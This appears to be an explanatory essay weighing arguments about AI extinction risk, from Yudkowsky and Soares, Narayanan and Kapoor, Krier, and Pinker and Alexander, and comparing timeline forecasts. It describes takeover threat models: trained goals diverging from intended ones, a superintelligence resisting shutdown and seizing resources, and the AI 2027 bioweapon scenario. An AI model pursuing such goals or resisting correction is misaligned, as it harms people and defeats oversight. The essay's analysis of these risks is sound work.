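One argument is that developers can't reliably choose an AI system's goals. They adjust a language model's numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because sweet food was nutritious. We then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy that taste but provide little or no nutrition. Similarly, a system trained to please people might end up pursuing something that only resembles pleasing them, and nobody would notice until it had the power to get it.

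In the episode, Williams and Shevlin considered whether future AI systems could cause human extinction and whether they would "want" to. The episode's published description doesn't give either man's answer. Shevlin is at least comfortable with the idea that machines want things. He helped write the defence of crediting language models with desires, and told Wisdom of Crowds that AI already has a kind of agency. One of that podcast's hosts preferred to think of AI systems as powerful tools capable of runaway failures. I doubt this disagreement matters much, because a chess program that steers towards checkmate is just as hard to beat whether or not it wants to win.

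Williams and Shevlin have also disagreed about whether it would be acceptable to design AI that genuinely loves being our servant. Williams is sympathetic to the idea and Shevlin much less so. Their question assumes that developers could choose what an AI loves, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is impossible with present methods. We can't infer from either man's answer whether he thinks developers could do this.

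The next premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would drive humanity extinct, even if it hated no one. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people might try to shut the system down or build a rival to it. This premise seems to me less secure than the one about training, because a system that cared about people even slightly could spare the Earth with little loss to its other projects. The argument therefore needs the system's goals to be wrong enough to exclude even slight concern for people.

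Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the superintelligence would win, though they don't claim to know how. Someone who plays chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. The world is less orderly than a chessboard, however, and *The Secret of Our Success*, a book on the episode's reading list, gives another reason for doubt. In it, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans came to dominate the planet mainly because cultures accumulate knowledge over generations, and much less because individuals are clever. If he is right, intelligence alone may bring less power than the chess comparison suggests. But a language model starts with a great deal of our accumulated knowledge, and a company can run thousands of copies that work together.

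Williams's scepticism about scale affects this step more directly than any other, since he takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful than its proponents expect. Shevlin's ten-year forecast suggests that he has less doubt about how capable the systems will be, although a system could be smarter than people without being able to defeat them.

Finally, the argument assumes there will be no second chance. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. If progress is incremental, as the takeaways from the seventh episode suggest, developers might get many smaller warnings first. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that some system must be the first able to overpower us, and that tests on weaker systems can't show how that system will behave once it can.

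The probability of extinction depends heavily on how these premises combine. If four independent premises each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it falls to about 13 per cent. Yudkowsky has criticised such calculations, with some justification, because the premises are not independent. A system capable enough to make one of them true is more likely to make the others true as well.

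Conspicuous Cognition also recommends *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues about a slower danger. In their scenario, AI gradually takes over the work that people do in the economy, culture and government, and institutions stop serving people they no longer need. This could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. It requires no attack by machines, no sudden leap in intelligence and no AI that aims to get rid of us, so someone who rejects most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument could still worry about it.

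Williams has given a numerical estimate for machine consciousness, but he does not appear to have published one for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

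## Reasons to expect slower and less drastic change

### Default scepticism

Williams starts doubting the superintelligence perspective before he looks at any evidence about AI. He writes that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Supporters of the perspective expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, so he thinks their prediction should start with a low probability, a position he calls "default scepticism".

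How low the chance is depends on the comparison. If only the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution count, there have been two such changes in roughly a thousand decades, and the chance that another begins in a given decade is about 0.2 per cent. But far more people do research now than in 8000 BC, so if discoveries come from research rather than the passing of time, a decade today should count for much more than a decade then. If the comparison is instead with electricity and the internet, such inventions are common enough that another would not be surprising, but they took decades to change how people live.

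Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, rather than factual disagreements about AI. That seems right about the starting probability, since we can't learn from testing a language model whether to compare it with farming or with the internet.

Enough evidence can still overcome a low starting probability. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach an even chance, a claim that starts at 0.2 per cent needs a ratio of about 500, one that starts at 2 per cent needs 49, and one that starts at 10 per cent needs 9. People often meet much larger ratios. A lottery draw has a one in many millions chance of producing a particular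 set of numbers, but we still believe the newspaper that prints them, because it would hardly ever print those numbers if they hadn't come up.

But responsible sceptics also expect most of the evidence that superintelligence's supporters cite. A sceptic who accepts that AI is improving fast has little reason to be surprised by METR's trend or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If both sides find such results about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the results count mainly against dismissive scepticism. Evidence that self-improvement was getting stronger with each generation of AI would distinguish the two views much better. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up comes closest, but it covers only one round of self-improvement.

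Default scepticism also has a poor recent record on what AI can do, as the superforecasters found with the Mathematical Olympiad, but its record on AI's social effects looks better. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, agree with Williams about Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, calling its technical predictions "eerily accurate". But they add that its predictions about social effects were, overall, not even directionally correct, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. One scenario is weak evidence, but it suggests that wild claims about AI's abilities deserve a higher starting probability than wild claims about their effects on the world.

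Williams thinks the more specific sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than its proponents expect. Self-improvement might be slower, for example, if AI did four fifths of AI research instantly but the remaining fifth, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before. Research would then be five times as fast, which is still very fast progress, but making the AI cleverer wouldn't speed it up further unless the AI also found a way to need fewer experiments.

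### Narayanan on adoption and power

Arvind Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, thinks similar bottlenecks will slow AI's effects on the rest of the economy. He and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect the big economic and social effects to take decades and think people can remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

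They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, and people deciding to use those products and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan gives an example in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent language models, a company builds one into a code editor, and individuals start making simple apps with it. Much later, people might adapt to a world in which each user tailors software to their own needs.

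Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two years to turn into a product and ten years to spread. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast, the total falls from 13 years to 10.3. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up the spread, which depends on training, habits, regulation and trust. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that changes to the way people work are the real bottleneck. When users complained after GPT-5's release that they missed the older model's "personality", he called this "a whole new switching cost". In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an episode of McLean and Zingales's podcast on capitalism, he also said that the present boom might be a bubble that bursts, with productive uses arriving gradually over the following couple of decades. The dot-com boom also ended in a crash, and productive uses of the internet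 spread gradually afterwards.

His other argument gave Ezra Klein the title for a podcast episode with him, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says that power belongs both to an AI system and to the environment people deploy it in, and that the environment "is something that we control". Being able to sign cheques, for example, gives an adviser more power than being brilliant does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside it, so an AI can't remove them just by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to break the pattern.

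This argument is strong for hospitals and schools, but much weaker for AI companies. A company can use a new model to do AI research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Self-improvement could therefore advance considerably while the rest of the economy was still adopting last year's products.

Another difficulty with "we control" is that the people who control AI's environment compete with one another. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post questions whether anything able to do that job deserves to be called "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that executives can still overrule the machine. But if the machine is usually right, and executives who overrule it lose business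 to those who don't, the right to overrule it may give them little control. Williams asks a similar question in the title of his own interview with Narayanan, which is whether thinking machines can be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Williams, who is willing to define it, doesn't go that far.

### Krier on bargaining

Séb Krier works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, so he presumably takes the prospect of AGI seriously. The title of Williams's interview with him includes "sand gods", "foom" and "p(doom)". "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, and "p(doom)" for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

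Krier is interested in how societies might adapt to AGI. *Seb Krier on AGI the Coasean Singularity*, Benzell and Fradkin's interview with him, is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can often settle conflicts by bargaining if bargaining is easy enough. It usually is too difficult; a factory, for example, can't negotiate separately with each of the 10,000 people who breathe its smoke. Krier has proposed that AI agents could negotiate on everyone's behalf, which would let people settle many disputes that now need a government or go unsettled.

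On this view, AI gives society new ways of coping as well as new problems, a possibility that forecasts of disaster tend to leave out. But bargaining protects people only if they have something to offer, someone enforces the deal, and the agents negotiating for them are loyal. Krier has discussed the problem of loyalty, which is more basic, with Emmett Shear, briefly the interim head of OpenAI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*.

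### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker is more dismissive of extinction than either Narayanan or Krier. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that having it doesn't give anyone a particular end. He said humans like to dominate each other because evolution made us compete, and nobody has to build the same drive into a machine. He returned to the question with Shermer (2026) in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, which also covers what "superintelligence" means and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from.

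Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on AI having a drive to dominate, because power helps with almost any goal. Pinker needs a reason to think that developers will choose AI's goals well or that people will be able to stop a system whose goals are bad.

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks formal debates reward zingers. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which a machine built to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material.

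One of the four arguments in Pinker's letter is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, one will eventually be more intelligent than we are. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no good argument that it will level off just short of human ability. He also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found a similar pattern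 in rats and other primates. Likewise, the AI systems that are best at translation also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

The comparison between AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models usually get more training of almost every kind, which alone could make their abilities rise together. But Alexander's argument only requires AI to overtake us at the abilities that matter for gaining power, even if it improves unevenly, and nothing in Pinker's argument rules this out. The point about experiments is better, though it mostly concerns speed. A superhuman chemist would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, but there is much less waiting in fields like mathematics, where a superhuman AI could check a proof in minutes.

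Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record on AI. By his account, Pinker already doubted in 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would still fail at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone adds one to the two already there. In 2023 he noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust Pinker's judgment of AI's limits, but they don't affect his argument about the drive to dominate, which doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

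Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He begins with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence ends poverty and cures most diseases, then decides that people are in its way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He points out that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. That is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027.

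His criticism is stronger against Alexander's estimate of the probability of extinction, which has ranged from one in five to one in three. Nobody can check such a figure against past cases, because there are none. But "preposterous" implies a probability close to zero, which is just as hard to check.

### No knockdown arguments

Williams is less confident than Pinker sounds. He knows of no "knockdown" sceptical argument, so he thinks sceptics must accept that "the crazy AI people" might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

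Let *p* be the probability that the superintelligence perspective is right, *B* the harm that a policy would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the policy if it isn't. The policy is worth adopting when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is four times *C*, *p* has to exceed 20 per cent, but if *B* is 99 times *C*, it only has to exceed 1 per cent. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is unlikely can therefore still support expensive precautions.

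This doesn't justify every precaution. *B* has to be the harm that the policy would prevent, and a badly designed pause might prevent very little. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, in which case the likely dangers are familiar ones such as inequality. They want governments to concentrate on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks. Both would be useful whichever side is right. But nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience isn't enough for anyone who considers extinction a serious possibility.

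### "Directionally correct"

Williams also argues that the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change. If the predicted direction is right, the problems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares will still arrive, but later or in a milder form, and governments will have longer to prepare.

That extra time would let developers see more failures in weaker systems and lawmakers correct bad rules. But "slow" in this debate may mean the 2040s, and children who started school in 2026 will be only about 18 or 19 in 2040. If a government would need ten years to negotiate a treaty on AI, a 15-year forecast isn't a reason for it to wait.

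Calling the prediction about transformation "directionally correct" is weaker praise than it is for the other two predictions, because its direction is only that AI will change how people live. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that much, since they count electricity as a normal technology. Kokotajlo's old scenario also suggests that someone can be right about where the technology is going and wrong about the direction of its social effects. Williams's point therefore supports preparing for very capable AI more than it supports any detailed account of what such AI will do to us.

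### Is there a middle ground?

Williams's position looks like a compromise between AI as normal technology and *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide has a section on why such a "middle ground" is hard to find, and their main thesis suggests one reason. They disagree with *AI 2027* about how AI gains power as well as when, so a date halfway between the two forecasts would still leave the first question open. If the limits on AI's power lie outside AI, they will still be there when much better systems arrive, whether in 2027 or 2047. If a sufficiently capable AI can get round those limits, transformation might follow quickly once such a system exists.

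This is a fair objection to anyone who averages the two views, but it doesn't rule out a middle position. Someone can be unsure which account is true and give some probability to each. The limits could also hold in some places and fail in others. A hospital can take ten years to adopt an AI system, but an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in the hospital's software doesn't need the hospital to adopt anything. Williams's suggestion that superintelligence may be uneven fits the idea that limits vary. To make it a full alternative, he would have to say which limits will hold and for how long.

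Narayanan and Kapoor are also closer to the middle than they suggest. They accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising. The world they describe has far more advanced AI than today's, and they don't claim to know what will come after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about factories but could not have predicted computers.

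### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Well-informed people still disagree about timing by more than a decade. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the update think it will probably arrive in 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whom Williams cites as a responsible sceptic, expects a longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo in Patel's episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on 27 November.

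| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI able to replace the best AI researchers probably arrives in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down; 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50 per cent chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
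| Erdil | About 20 per cent chance of the same explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative economic and social effects take decades |

The forecasts are for different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Full automation, for example, requires machines that can do physical work. The AI Futures Project also relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR found at Anthropic that reasonable ways of measuring such a speed-up can give very different results.

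Erdil and Kokotajlo are closer than their reputations suggest on the one event that both men forecast. Patel expected a debate and found that they agreed on a lot, including that the world needs a plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. They disagreed more about how well future AI systems will treat us and how reassuring it is that current ones are mostly nice. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.
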